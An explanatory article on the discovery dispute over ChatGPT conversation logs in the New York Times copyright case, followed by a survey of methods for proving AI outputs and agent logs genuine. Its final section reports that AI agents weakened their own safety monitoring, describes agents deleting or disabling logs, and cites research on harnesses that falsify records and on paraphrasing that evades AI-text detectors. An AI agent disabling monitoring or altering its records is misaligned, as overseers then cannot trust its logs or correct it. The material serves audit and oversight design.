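The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. The Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the Center for Investigative Reporting and others later sued too, and a federal court in Manhattan handles the cases together. The publishers claim that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them for users. In May 2024 they asked for all conversations related to their articles, which was like a standing order at a clipping bureau, except that it covered existing material instead of future material.

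OpenAI answered that it couldn't readily search its log of tens of billions of conversations. It compressed older conversations and moved them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remained searchable. To find every mention of The New York Times, it would have had to decompress them all.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides what evidence each side must hand over, and District Judge Sidney Stein, who runs the case, hears objections to Wang's orders.

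### The order to stop deleting

During the lawsuit, OpenAI kept deleting conversations, many at users' request. In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI keep everything. She refused, but asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May it still hadn't committed to doing so. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, required OpenAI from then on to preserve all the outputs it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion.

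Law360's *OpenAI* (2025) reported that OpenAI objected to the order as an "unprecedented" violation of privacy. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

Even a modest tendency of this kind would distort a sample. Suppose 60 in every million conversations contain a copied article, and users delete 30% of those but only 10% of the rest. About 900,000 conversations remain, 42 of them with copied articles. The share falls from 0.006% to 0.0047%, so an estimate based on the surviving conversations would be about a fifth too low, however large the sample.

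OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) told users that the company had "restored your right to remove them".

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

Since OpenAI wouldn't search the whole log, the two sides discussed a sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, according to an objection OpenAI (2025) filed that November. OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked Wang for 120 million, then accepted 20 million but reserved the right to ask for more.

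In July the publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would contain relevant outputs. If that is right, the three sample sizes compare as follows:

| Conversations in sample | Relevant ones expected | Margin of error in their number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200 to 1,200 | 14% to 6% |
| 120 million | 1,200 to 7,200 | 6% to 2% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 to 84,000 | Under 2% |

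Twenty million logs are enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces the publishers' work, if the sample is representative, but far too few to show which articles it has reproduced. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. At most a tiny fraction of those could appear in 1,200 conversations. A small newspaper whose articles account for 1% of the copying might find between two and twelve examples.

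The sample was also limited to consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and excluded business accounts and the API. Making it larger would not have removed these limits.

### Search terms or the whole sample

In August 2025 the publishers gave OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations, and OpenAI began to decompress and de-identify them. The two sides then discovered that they disagreed about what OpenAI would hand over. The publishers expected all the conversations, while OpenAI expected to search them and provide only the matches.

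On 30 October OpenAI filed a detailed proposal with three methods:

- search terms, such as the name of a newspaper;
- n-gram matching, which looks for sequences of words that also appear in the publishers' articles;
- classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type, to describe the remaining conversations without revealing their text.

On 10 November, the court entered Wang's order requiring OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She refused to reconsider on 3 December, mainly because conversations without any copied text could still matter to OpenAI's *fair use* defence. Under this doctrine, US copyright law allows some uses of protected work without permission. Courts decide which ones partly by asking what the use is for and whether it harms the market for the original.

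A search for copied sentences would miss conversations that support each side's case. For example, a request for help with a poem supports OpenAI's argument that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to newspapers. If someone asks for a summary of the day's news instead of reading a paper, that conversation supports the publishers, even if ChatGPT's wording is entirely new.

In a brief of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) accepted that the other conversations had some general relevance, but argued that classifiers could show how people use ChatGPT without exposing millions of private chats. This is a good argument for broad habits, because a random sample of 10,000 conversations, rather than 20 million, would be enough to estimate the share of any common use to within one percentage point. But the publishers would have had to trust the classifiers of the company they were suing, or read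 enough conversations to test them.

The whole sample was more useful for checking what OpenAI's searches had missed. N-gram matching is good at finding verbatim copies, but it can miss a close paraphrase or a passage in which ChatGPT changed every sixth word. Even if OpenAI had let the publishers check a large random selection of the conversations its search left out, that selection might have contained no relevant ones, because they are so rare.

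Nobody was going to read all 20 million conversations, so the publishers' experts would also have to search them by computer. The dispute was largely about who would write the searches and whether they could change them after seeing the results. OpenAI wanted the two sides to agree on search terms first. The publishers objected that negotiating terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy, and OpenAI replied that both sides had already exchanged search terms elsewhere in the case. Negotiated searches in the 2008 TREC tests found only about a quarter of the relevant documents, which gave the publishers another reason for caution.

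### The weight-loss chats

OpenAI relied on *Nichols v. Noom*, a 2021 case from the same court. The plaintiffs had asked the weight-loss company Noom for its users' chats with an automated coach. Judge Parker worried that Noom would hand over irrelevant material about people's food anxieties and "life stressors", so she ordered the parties to find the relevant chats with search terms. She ruled that the plaintiffs weren't entitled to see the rest of the chats from users in a group of 2,500 who hadn't complained.

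OpenAI argued that its case was stronger because 8,000 times as many conversations were at stake. That figure comes from dividing 20 million conversations by 2,500 people. It is probably too high, because each person may have had many chats. A better argument is that the chats in *Noom* came from members of the group the plaintiffs represented, whereas most of the ChatGPT users had nothing to do with the copyright case.

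Wang reasoned that *Noom* was different because the chats that the search terms left out in that case were irrelevant. OpenAI's defence depended on how people used ChatGPT in general, which made ordinary conversations relevant evidence.

She had also cited a California case in which Anthropic produced five million prompts and their outputs to music publishers. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered to hand over that sample unfiltered, so the California judge never had to decide whether to require it. OpenAI's account seems right, although a joint filing by the news publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) quoted OpenAI's lawyer calling the case "the most pertinent and relevant" on how to sample conversations.

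Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he wrote that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". District judges apply this lenient test when a party objects to a magistrate judge's order. Stein also held that Wang didn't have to explain why she had rejected search terms, because she had explained why she was ordering the whole sample. Another judge could therefore accept search terms in a similar case without contradicting him.

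### Was 99.99% of the sample irrelevant?

OpenAI repeatedly stated that the publishers themselves had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant. The publishers called this "simply false".

In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) explained that the number came from the publishers' own July estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations contain relevant outputs, which would leave at least 99.994% that don't. The subtraction is correct, but the publishers had made the estimate to work out how large a sample they needed to find uses of their content. It didn't cover conversations that might matter to fair use.

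The publishers pointed instead to OpenAI's own research, which they read as showing that 14–24% of users ask ChatGPT about people, current events, products and recipes, the kinds of thing they publish. OpenAI replied that the study's category was "seeking information", and that questions such as how to poach an egg or how many stars are in the Milky Way have no bearing on a newspaper's claims. The egg is a poor example, because the publishers had mentioned recipes and a recipe from ChatGPT might well replace one from a newspaper. The question about stars is much further from what they sell.

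The two sides were counting different things. In a sample of 20 million conversations, the lower estimate is that at most 1,200 contain or use the publishers' articles, while the higher estimate is that 2.8 to 4.8 million might compete with those articles. Even by the higher estimate, at least three-quarters of the sample has no obvious connection to news, though OpenAI could use those conversations as evidence that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things.

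### What de-identification leaves in

According to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026), Wang considered three safeguards sufficient to protect users. The sample was a small part of the log, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited who could see it and how they could use it. OpenAI said only the publishers' outside lawyers and their technical consultants would have access.

A small sample protects people whose conversations are not in it. If the log held 20 billion conversations, a random sample of 20 million would include one in a thousand. But someone with 500 conversations in the log would still have a 39% chance of having at least one in the sample.

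De-identification removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. OpenAI stressed that it was never meant to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone directly, such as medical details, source code or a trading strategy. A combination of harmless details can also reveal who wrote something. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them. Similarly, removing the name of a ChatGPT user who writes about missing the last penalty in a particular cup final won't hide who they are.

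The publishers called OpenAI's concern for privacy a pretext. They pointed out that they had already agreed to wait about 90 days for OpenAI to remove identifying details, and that in two years of litigation nobody had accused them of breaking the protective order. But a protective order can only deter or punish misuse. Strangers still read the conversations, and some users would mind that. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that the order should frighten even people who hope the news organisations win.

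OpenAI also accused The Times of a double standard. The newspaper had successfully resisted handing over 82,150 logs of its staff's use of an internal AI tool, partly because they could reveal confidential reporting. Courts give journalists special protection for such material, which explains some of the difference. But The Times was also in court to claim that protection, and the ChatGPT users had no chance to object to OpenAI handing over their logs.

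OpenAI relied mainly on a 2010 appeals court decision against giving a regulator thousands of wiretapped phone calls before narrowing them to the relevant ones. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. The people on the phone didn't know that anyone was recording them. Stein's distinction is sound but limited, because someone who tells a chatbot about an illness has chosen to share it with OpenAI, not with a newspaper's lawyers.

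### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI first produced the 20 million conversations on 15 December 2025, before Stein had ruled on its objection. It had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. At a hearing on 15 January, Wang called the number "mind boggling" and the data "unusable".

OpenAI had warned in November that it would strengthen its de-identification if it had to hand over the whole sample, because it had designed its original process for a sample already narrowed to relevant conversations. It described the resulting redactions as "intentionally robust". Wang didn't accept this as an excuse after months of argument over the same conversations.

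Suppose ChatGPT has copied this sentence from an article: "Mayor Jane Smith told The Daily News on Tuesday that the city would close 12 schools." A tool that removes names, organisations, dates and numbers would leave "Mayor ▇ told ▇ on ▇ that the city would close ▇ schools." The original contains nine overlapping sequences of eight words. The longest unbroken run in the redacted version is five words, so a search for eight-word matches finds nothing, and neither does a search for "Daily News".

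Longer passages don't solve the problem if the redactions are frequent enough. If a tool removes words at random, the share of eight-word sequences that survive intact is:

| Words removed | Sequences that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 43% |
| 1 in 4 | 10% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.4% |

Real redactions aren't random, and they probably hid more copying from the publishers than random ones would have. News reports are full of names, places, dates and figures, so a tool that redacts such details would damage a copied article more than a conversation about how to write a poem. The publishers would then underestimate copying even if they allowed for the average number of redactions.

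OpenAI could have avoided some of this by comparing the conversations with the publishers' articles before redaction and leaving the matching passages unredacted, since the names in them were already public. It would still have needed to redact the rest of each conversation, where the user might have mentioned a relative or an employer.

OpenAI produced a less redacted version of the logs on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. The publishers say it still hides many of their names and web addresses. When they search it for their newspapers and find few results, they can't tell whether ChatGPT rarely mentioned them or the redaction tool removed the mentions.

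### Deleted and substituted conversations

The final sample also differed from the one the publishers had selected. According to the publishers, OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations, about 5% of the sample, because it had deleted the originals after the publishers chose them. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a "processing error". The publishers said about 10% of the sample was replaced, though these two figures add up to closer to 9%.

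Replacing missing conversations does little harm if they were lost at random, because the proportions of different kinds of conversation stay about the same. The publishers argue that these losses weren't random, and that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched material from the web before answering. Those conversations are the most likely to show ChatGPT using a current news article.

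The damage the substitutions could do depends on what the publishers want to measure. Replacing 10% of a sample can change the share of a common use by at most 10 percentage points. If 20% of the final sample is about news, the original share was between 10% and 30%. But copied articles are so rare that the two million missing conversations could have contained nearly all of them. This is unlikely, but studying the remaining 18 million can't rule it out.

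Compression is less serious than deletion because the text still exists, but recovering it can take so much work that the effect is similar. In an August 2025 declaration, an OpenAI engineer, Vincent Monaco, described the time and computing needed to retrieve, decompress and de-identify even 20 million conversations. The publishers had asked OpenAI much earlier to search each month's conversations before compressing or deleting them. OpenAI keeps conversations in searchable form for about 30 days, so a monthly search could have avoided most of that work. OpenAI would have been searching new material as it arrived, much as a clipping bureau did.

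### Another 88 million conversations

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these conversations dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as anonymous and "recently discovered".

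Conversations from before the filter could show how often the model copied articles when nothing stopped it. A later sample measures only the copying that got past the filter, so it better reflects what users see but is less useful for estimating what the model had memorised. The earlier conversations, however, include none in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. OpenAI also argued that they were incomplete and not representative, so a copying rate calculated from them might not apply to ChatGPT as a whole.

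OpenAI also sought records from the Times, which had attached a set of copied articles to its original complaint as Exhibit J. In March 2026 OpenAI asked Wang to make the newspaper hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and let OpenAI's lawyers question the consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The request was reasonable, because how to interpret an output that reproduces an article depends on whether the prompt quoted the first half and asked for the rest. It would also help to know how many attempts had failed.

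### The accusation that OpenAI could search all along

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed for two years that it couldn't search its conversations for their articles, although it had already built and used tools for such searches. Much of the evidence is testimony that the public can't read, because long passages of the published motion are blacked out.

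The allegation concerns Project Giraffe, an internal effort to deal with copying by OpenAI's models. In the motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) trace it back to May 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and allege that OpenAI

- built a filter that could block copied text, reportedly a Bloom filter, which recognises stored passages without keeping their wording (the public version blacks out the type);
- had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations by June 2023, which it de-identified, and later had another 10 million;
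- built tools to test for copying, and told the court nothing about what they could do.

The two sets add up to the 88 million in Wang's March order. If OpenAI already had both sets in searchable form, the parties may have spent much of 2025 negotiating over a sample that was harder to prepare and, for some purposes, less useful.

Monaco had given the court five sworn declarations and was also OpenAI's official witness on these matters. He first testified in January 2026. Wang found him poorly prepared and ordered another three and a half hours of questioning, according to a news report that Currier reposted. The publishers say he made the crucial admissions in that second session, on 8 April.

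Some of OpenAI's statements could be true even if the allegation is largely right. A tool that checks 78 million prepared conversations can't search tens of billions of compressed ones, and a filter for new outputs doesn't open old files. OpenAI told the court in February that the Giraffe tests were meant to answer a different but closely related question to the publishers'. It also said the 78 million conversations were copied from the same log as the 20 million, so they weren't a new source.

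Monaco's May 2025 declaration is harder to explain this way. Monaco stated that OpenAI had no mechanism to search a large dataset of conversations for specific content, even after decompressing them, and would have to design one. If OpenAI had already searched tens of millions of conversations for copied articles, this statement was at best misleading. The public version doesn't show exactly what Monaco admitted, so outsiders can't yet judge how direct the contradiction is.

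In May 2026 OpenAI also told the publishers that the 78 million conversations had been available to inspect since April 2025, on a computer it had set up for examining training data. The publishers replied that this "makes no sense", since OpenAI had spent months opposing their request for the same conversations on privacy grounds. Either OpenAI's lawyers didn't know where the data was, or they knew and didn't say so. Either way, the publishers had access to evidence they had no practical way to recognise.

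The publishers also allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after Wang's May 2025 order and took no steps to comply with it. They say OpenAI has deleted billions of consumer conversations and nearly all its API logs since the lawsuit began. In February 2026, Wang said that whether OpenAI had obeyed the order was a continuing issue.

Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "OpenAI lied to the Times, the Daily News plaintiffs, the public and the court." In its August reply, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI also said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars providing evidence. It considers its conduct routine for a large lawsuit, according to Mealey's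 *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations but let the publishers use them as examples of how ChatGPT works. They also want payment of their legal costs and a finding, which OpenAI could not dispute before the jury, that the log contains "substantial and systematic" copying of their work.

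If the court finds that OpenAI's deletions and replacements distorted the sample, barring OpenAI from using it would be a natural response. The finding about copying would go much further, because a penalty would settle a question that the sample was supposed to answer by counting. The publishers themselves estimated that relevant outputs occur in at most six conversations in 100,000, though that would still be up to 1.2 million across 20 billion conversations. But if OpenAI destroyed the evidence needed for a better count, it would be unfair to make the publishers bear the uncertainty.

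No ruling on the sanctions motion is known. Rijo reported that on 2 November 2026 the parties were also still waiting for Stein to decide whether the fair use question needs a trial.

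## Can an output be proved genuine without a published copy?

The publishers suing OpenAI have to take its word for what the log contained before it deleted and replaced conversations. Libraries never had to trust a newspaper in this way, because they had their own copies. Cryptography can do part of the work that those copies did, but someone who asks for proof that an output is genuine may be asking any of four questions:

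1. Did this model produce the text?
2. When did it do so?
3. Has anyone altered the record since?
4. Is the log complete?

A second copy of a newspaper settled the first three at once, and a reader who turned every page could also see everything else in that issue. No method for AI outputs can settle all four:

| Method | Which model? | When? | Altered since? | Log complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
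| Provider's signature | On the provider's word | On the provider's word | Yes, unless the provider did it | No |
| Outside timestamp | No | Latest possible date | Yes | No |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree | No | Order of the entries | Yes, if an outsider kept an earlier hash | No |
| Search of the provider's store | Yes, if the text is still there | If the store's dates are right | No | No |
| Watermark | At best, whose model | No | No | No |
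| Running the model again | Whether it would write this text | No | Often | No |

### Signatures and timestamps

To sign a record, a provider computes the record's hash and processes it with a secret key, a long number that only the provider has. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can use the public key to sign. If a user changes "You can stop taking the tablets" to "You must stop taking the tablets", the hash changes and the check fails.

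A signed chat would be far better evidence than a screenshot. The user could show it to a court years later, even if the provider had deleted its own copy. Existing platforms offer no reliable way to do this, as Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VCT*, their design for chat records that outsiders can check.

The provider can still change its own copy and sign it again. But if the user kept the first version, the two conflicting records would both have valid signatures, which would be strong evidence against the provider. In Xing and colleagues' design, the user also signs, so neither side can later deny the conversation.

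*AEX* (2026) proposes signing API responses and lists the limits of doing so. A signature shows that a trusted issuer signed a particular request and output, but not whether the answer is true, which version of the model ran, or whether a hidden system prompt influenced the answer. A provider that quietly switched to a cheaper model could still produce valid signatures.

The provider also writes the date, so it could backdate a record. To prevent this, the user or the provider can send the record's hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the text. Someone who had Grok's wrong answer about the Ryanair window could use such a stamp to show that the answer existed before Full Fact published its article. The stamp gives only the latest date the text could have been written, because anyone can have an old text stamped today.

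### Linking the records together

Signing each record separately doesn't show whether a provider has removed a record or changed the order. In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters the fifth entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the sixth. Recomputing the sixth and all later entries would hide the change, unless an outsider has kept one of the original later hashes for comparison.

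Checking one entry against the latest hash in a chain means going through every entry in between, which could be billions. A *Merkle tree* arranges the hashes in pairs to avoid this. With four transcripts, the provider

- computes a hash of each transcript, H1 to H4;
- hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, and H3 and H4 together to get H34;
- hashes H12 and H34 together to get a single hash, the *root*, and publishes it.

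Suppose a user later has to prove that the third transcript was in the log. The provider supplies H4 and H12. An auditor hashes the transcript to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, and combines that with H12. If the result matches the published root, the log contained that exact transcript. The auditor needs only two hashes from the provider and doesn't see the other three transcripts.

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. Proving that an entry is in a log of 2^30 entries, about 1.07 billion, takes 30 hashes. A hash is usually 32 bytes, so the proof is 960 bytes. For a log of three billion outputs, roughly a day's worth for ChatGPT in 2025, a proof would need 32 hashes. Practical proofs may be somewhat larger. *Right to History* (2026) cites a figure of 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

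Web browsers already rely on such trees. A website has a certificate that helps a browser confirm it has reached the real site, such as a bank's. If a company issues a certificate for the bank's address to a fraudster, the fraudster can impersonate the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of certificates that let the bank watch for any it didn't request, much as a clipping bureau's client could keep a standing order for mentions of its own name.

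A log's operator also has to prove that entries are only added, never changed or removed. Suppose a log of four entries grows to seven. Its new root is the hash of the old root together with one hash that covers the three new entries. Anyone who kept the old root needs only that extra hash to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged.

Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator could show different people different versions of the log. Each version would pass every check until two people compared roots. To detect this, Xing and colleagues have a user's devices exchange signed roots. An AI provider could also print its root in a newspaper every day. The root would take up 64 characters, and the provider couldn't change the copies in libraries.

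Users can edit their questions and ask for new answers during a conversation, so a provider that kept only the final version would lose the answer that made the user try again. Xing and colleagues' design starts a new branch for each edit or new answer and keeps the old branch. For a conversation with 21 kilobytes of text, the hashes and signatures increased storage by 0.9%.

### Searching the provider's store

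If nobody signed an output, the provider may still be able to identify it by searching stored outputs. The provider stores every output, compares a submitted text with all of them, and reports a match if the most similar one passes a threshold. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* and tested it on texts that another program had reworded.

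The largest test used two stores of 15 million outputs each, one based on books and the other on Wikipedia. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of human-written texts would match by mistake. At that threshold, the search found 97% of the paraphrased book outputs and 80% of the paraphrased Wikipedia outputs. The search always finds an unaltered text of reasonable length. Matching on shared words worked better than comparing embeddings, probably because a paraphrase keeps many of the original's rarer words.

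A real store would be much larger. Going from one million outputs to 15 million lowered the Wikipedia rate from 90% to 80%. Two more fifteenfold increases would bring the store to about 3.4 billion outputs, little more than a day of ChatGPT's traffic in 2025. If each increase lowered the rate by another ten percentage points, it would fall to about 60%. This extrapolation is crude. Krishna and colleagues expected better search methods to help, and limiting a search to the weeks in which a student could have written an essay would also help. The researchers thought that only a provider could run a test with billions of outputs, and no provider is known to have published one.

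The method has other limits:

- With 20-word texts, it found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases. Performance levelled off at about 50 words.
- A provider can search only its own outputs, so the method misses text from other companies' models and from models that people run on their own computers.
- A model may recite something a person wrote, such as the Gettysburg Address. The store then contains the speech, and the search attributes it to the model.
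- A 1% error rate is high for accusations. Among 500 students who wrote their own essays, about five would get a false match.

Even an exact match shows only that the model produced the words, not that it composed them. A user could paste in someone else's essay and ask the model to repeat it. The provider would have to check the prompt to see whether this had happened.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that a provider facing a lawsuit could use its store to prove its innocence. This argument is weak if only the provider controls the store. Finding no match is poor evidence in the provider's favour, because the output may be among those it deleted after 30 days. A match is still good evidence against the provider, which has no reason to invent one.

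### Watermarks

A provider can also mark the text itself. Before choosing each token, the program uses a secret rule to divide the possible tokens into two groups and slightly favours one of them. Readers don't notice, but a detector that has the rule can count the favoured tokens.

Rewording removes some watermarks. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, the heaviest paraphrasing reduced detection of one model's watermark from 100% to 57%. Light editing usually leaves enough of the watermark's favoured tokens for detection. This helps catch copied essays, but it makes a watermark a poor way to settle what a chatbot wrote, since a text can keep its watermark after someone deletes the word "not".

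Without a watermark, detection depends on how much AI writing differs from human writing. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) reviews proofs that even the best detector approaches random guessing as the two become alike, although longer texts make detection easier. Searching stored outputs avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how human the text sounds.

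### Running the model again

Asking a chatbot the same question again usually produces a different text. A checker who has the model, the full prompt and the seed can use a better test from *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which feeds the claimed output back into the model and checks at each position whether the model would have chosen that token.

In one common way of drawing tokens, the program adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers, so the checker gets the same ones. With invented figures and a temperature of 1, one position might look like this:

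| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.50 | 0.10 | 2.60 |
| B | 1.35 | 1.60 | 2.95 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

The model should write B. If the record has C, C's total is 1.65 too low. Rounding can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied, but it can't cause a gap that large. In the researchers' tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, usually only two or three tokens were plausible.

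Karvonen and colleagues mainly wanted to catch providers that secretly run a cheaper, compressed version of a model. Detecting this took about 300 tokens, because a compressed model still writes most of the same tokens as the original. A forged word should often be easier to spot, since the forger chooses it for its meaning, not its total.

The result shows what the model would write with a certain prompt and seed, but not that the model wrote it for this user on that day. Someone who can choose the seed could keep trying seeds until the model produces something outrageous, and an answer that comes up once in 1,000 runs would take about 1,000 tries. The provider would therefore have to fix the seed before generating the answer and include it in the signed record.

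Other methods make the second run match exactly. *LLM-42* drafts tokens by the usual fast method, then checks them with a repeatable one and goes back wherever the two differ. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper about a commercial service, proposes settling disputes by running the model again and comparing the results bit for bit. If only part of an output is disputed, such as one sentence, the checker can regenerate just that part. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) describes doing this by giving the model the prompt and everything before the disputed part.

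All these checks need a copy of the model, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their leading chatbots. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead has the provider publish a *commitment*, which works like a hash of the model and ties the provider to that model without revealing it. The provider then proves mathematically, for queries an auditor selects, that its calculations stayed close enough to the committed model's.

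Proving every answer in this way would be far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model, plus 23 days of preparation. Fingerprints of the model's internal calculations take much less computation, but they show only that the model could have processed the text. A provider could type any answer, run the model over it and get a valid fingerprint.

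### Outputs that never entered the log

Suppose a provider signs every entry in its log, arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and prints the root in a newspaper, but then answers one dangerous question without logging the answer. All the signatures and hashes are still valid, because none of them depends on the missing output. A log can also lose its latest entries undetected. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a hash chain still passes its check after such a loss, because every remaining link is intact.

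Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turn this into a short proof. Imagine that a company claims a person approved every email its AI agent sent, and that the agent's log is the only evidence:

- In one possible history, the agent sent two emails, both with approval, and logged both.
- In another, it also sent a third without approval and didn't log it.

The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. But the claim is true in the first case and false in the second, so the only safe verdict is that the log is not enough to tell whether the claim is true. Signatures don't help, because they are also the same in both logs.

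A claim that every email was approved is easier to disprove than to prove. A single unapproved email disproves it, but the auditor needs a complete list of approvals to identify one. Families who paid a bureau to watch for a name had the same difficulty.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and usually write their logs. They added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

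SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left material out of its logs even when nobody had tampered with them. When the model requested several actions at once, the harness rejected the request and recorded neither the request nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs had this kind of gap or a similar one. Those 19 logs contained nothing false and looked complete.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs, the best AI reader noticed about half of the changes and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered logs. Human readers, judging by majority vote, caught 37% of the changes.

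Browsers can force certificates to be logged by refusing any that aren't, which makes an unlogged certificate useless to its owner. Nothing similar forces an AI provider to log a chatbot's answers, because an unlogged answer is just as useful to the person who asked for it.

### Numbers, receipts and witnesses

A provider could number its outputs in sequence, so that an auditor who finds 4,817 and 4,819 in the log would know to ask for 4,818. Numbering would not reveal outputs missing from the end of the log, and a dishonest provider could send some outputs without a number.

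Receipts would help users catch such omissions. With each answer, the provider would send a signed promise to include it in the log, as certificate logs do for certificates. If the provider later couldn't prove that the answer was in the log, the receipt would be evidence against the provider.

How well this works depends on how many people check. If 1% of users do, a provider that omitted 1,000 outputs would have a 0.004% chance of escaping detection (0.99^1000), while one that omitted only ten would have a 90% chance (0.99^10). Users may also never present receipts for the worst outputs, because someone who got help with a fraud has no wish to prove it.

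A witness doesn't depend on the user's honesty. Dai and colleagues used one to keep a second record of everything that passed between the harness and the model. In a test with rules fixed in advance, they compared logs with this record and detected 64 of 66 altered logs, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the program that wrote it.

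A witness can record only what passes through it. The company's mail server could be the witness for an agent's emails. For a chatbot, the provider would have to send all its answers through a separate organisation, and the auditor would have to make sure there was no other route. That organisation would also have to stay independent of the provider, which might be paying for its service.

### What the proof costs users

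The witness could store the time and a hash of each output without reading the conversations, and an auditor could later compare these with the provider's log. Short answers need extra protection, because anyone can compute the hash of "Yes" and look for it. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to each answer before hashing it. But the witness might still learn who used the chatbot, when and how often, and a record of someone using it at 3 a.m. every night can be revealing even without the text.

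Letting people search a provider's stored outputs can also expose users. Even if the provider answers only yes or no, someone who suspects a colleague of asking about a particular illness could check whether a likely answer matches. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting the service to trusted people, such as teachers, and restricting the number of searches. They also argue that providers could temporarily refuse requests to delete conversations, since a student could otherwise erase the evidence. Providers would then be keeping millions of private conversations to settle a few disputes.

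A provider's signature makes it much harder for a user to claim that a stolen and published chat is fake, even if the user has deleted the original. In Xing and colleagues' design, deleting a conversation leaves behind a mark and a hash of its earlier state, so the deletion stays on record.

Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that encrypts its entries by default and can reveal them one at a time, though the paper states that the design doesn't try to guarantee completeness. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second record contain only what an auditor needs for the claim in question, with limits on access and storage time. For example, to check whether someone approved an email, the auditor needs the recipient, the time and a hash of the attachment, but not the attachment itself.

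### Agents that can reach their own logs

Newspapers had no influence over what a clipping bureau pasted on its slips, but an AI agent may have permission to edit files, change settings and restart programs on the computer that stores its log. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

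An agent can damage a record without intending to deceive anyone. It might delete a log to free up disk space, or turn off a logging program that is slowing down its work. The record has the same gap whatever the motive, so it is safest to store the log where the agent has no permission to change it.

Approvals need the same protection. In an invented case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's log contains a confirmation in an employee's name for an email to a press address. The mail server shows that the email was sent, but the separate system that issues permissions has no record of an approval. An auditor with only the agent's log would conclude that the employee approved the email.

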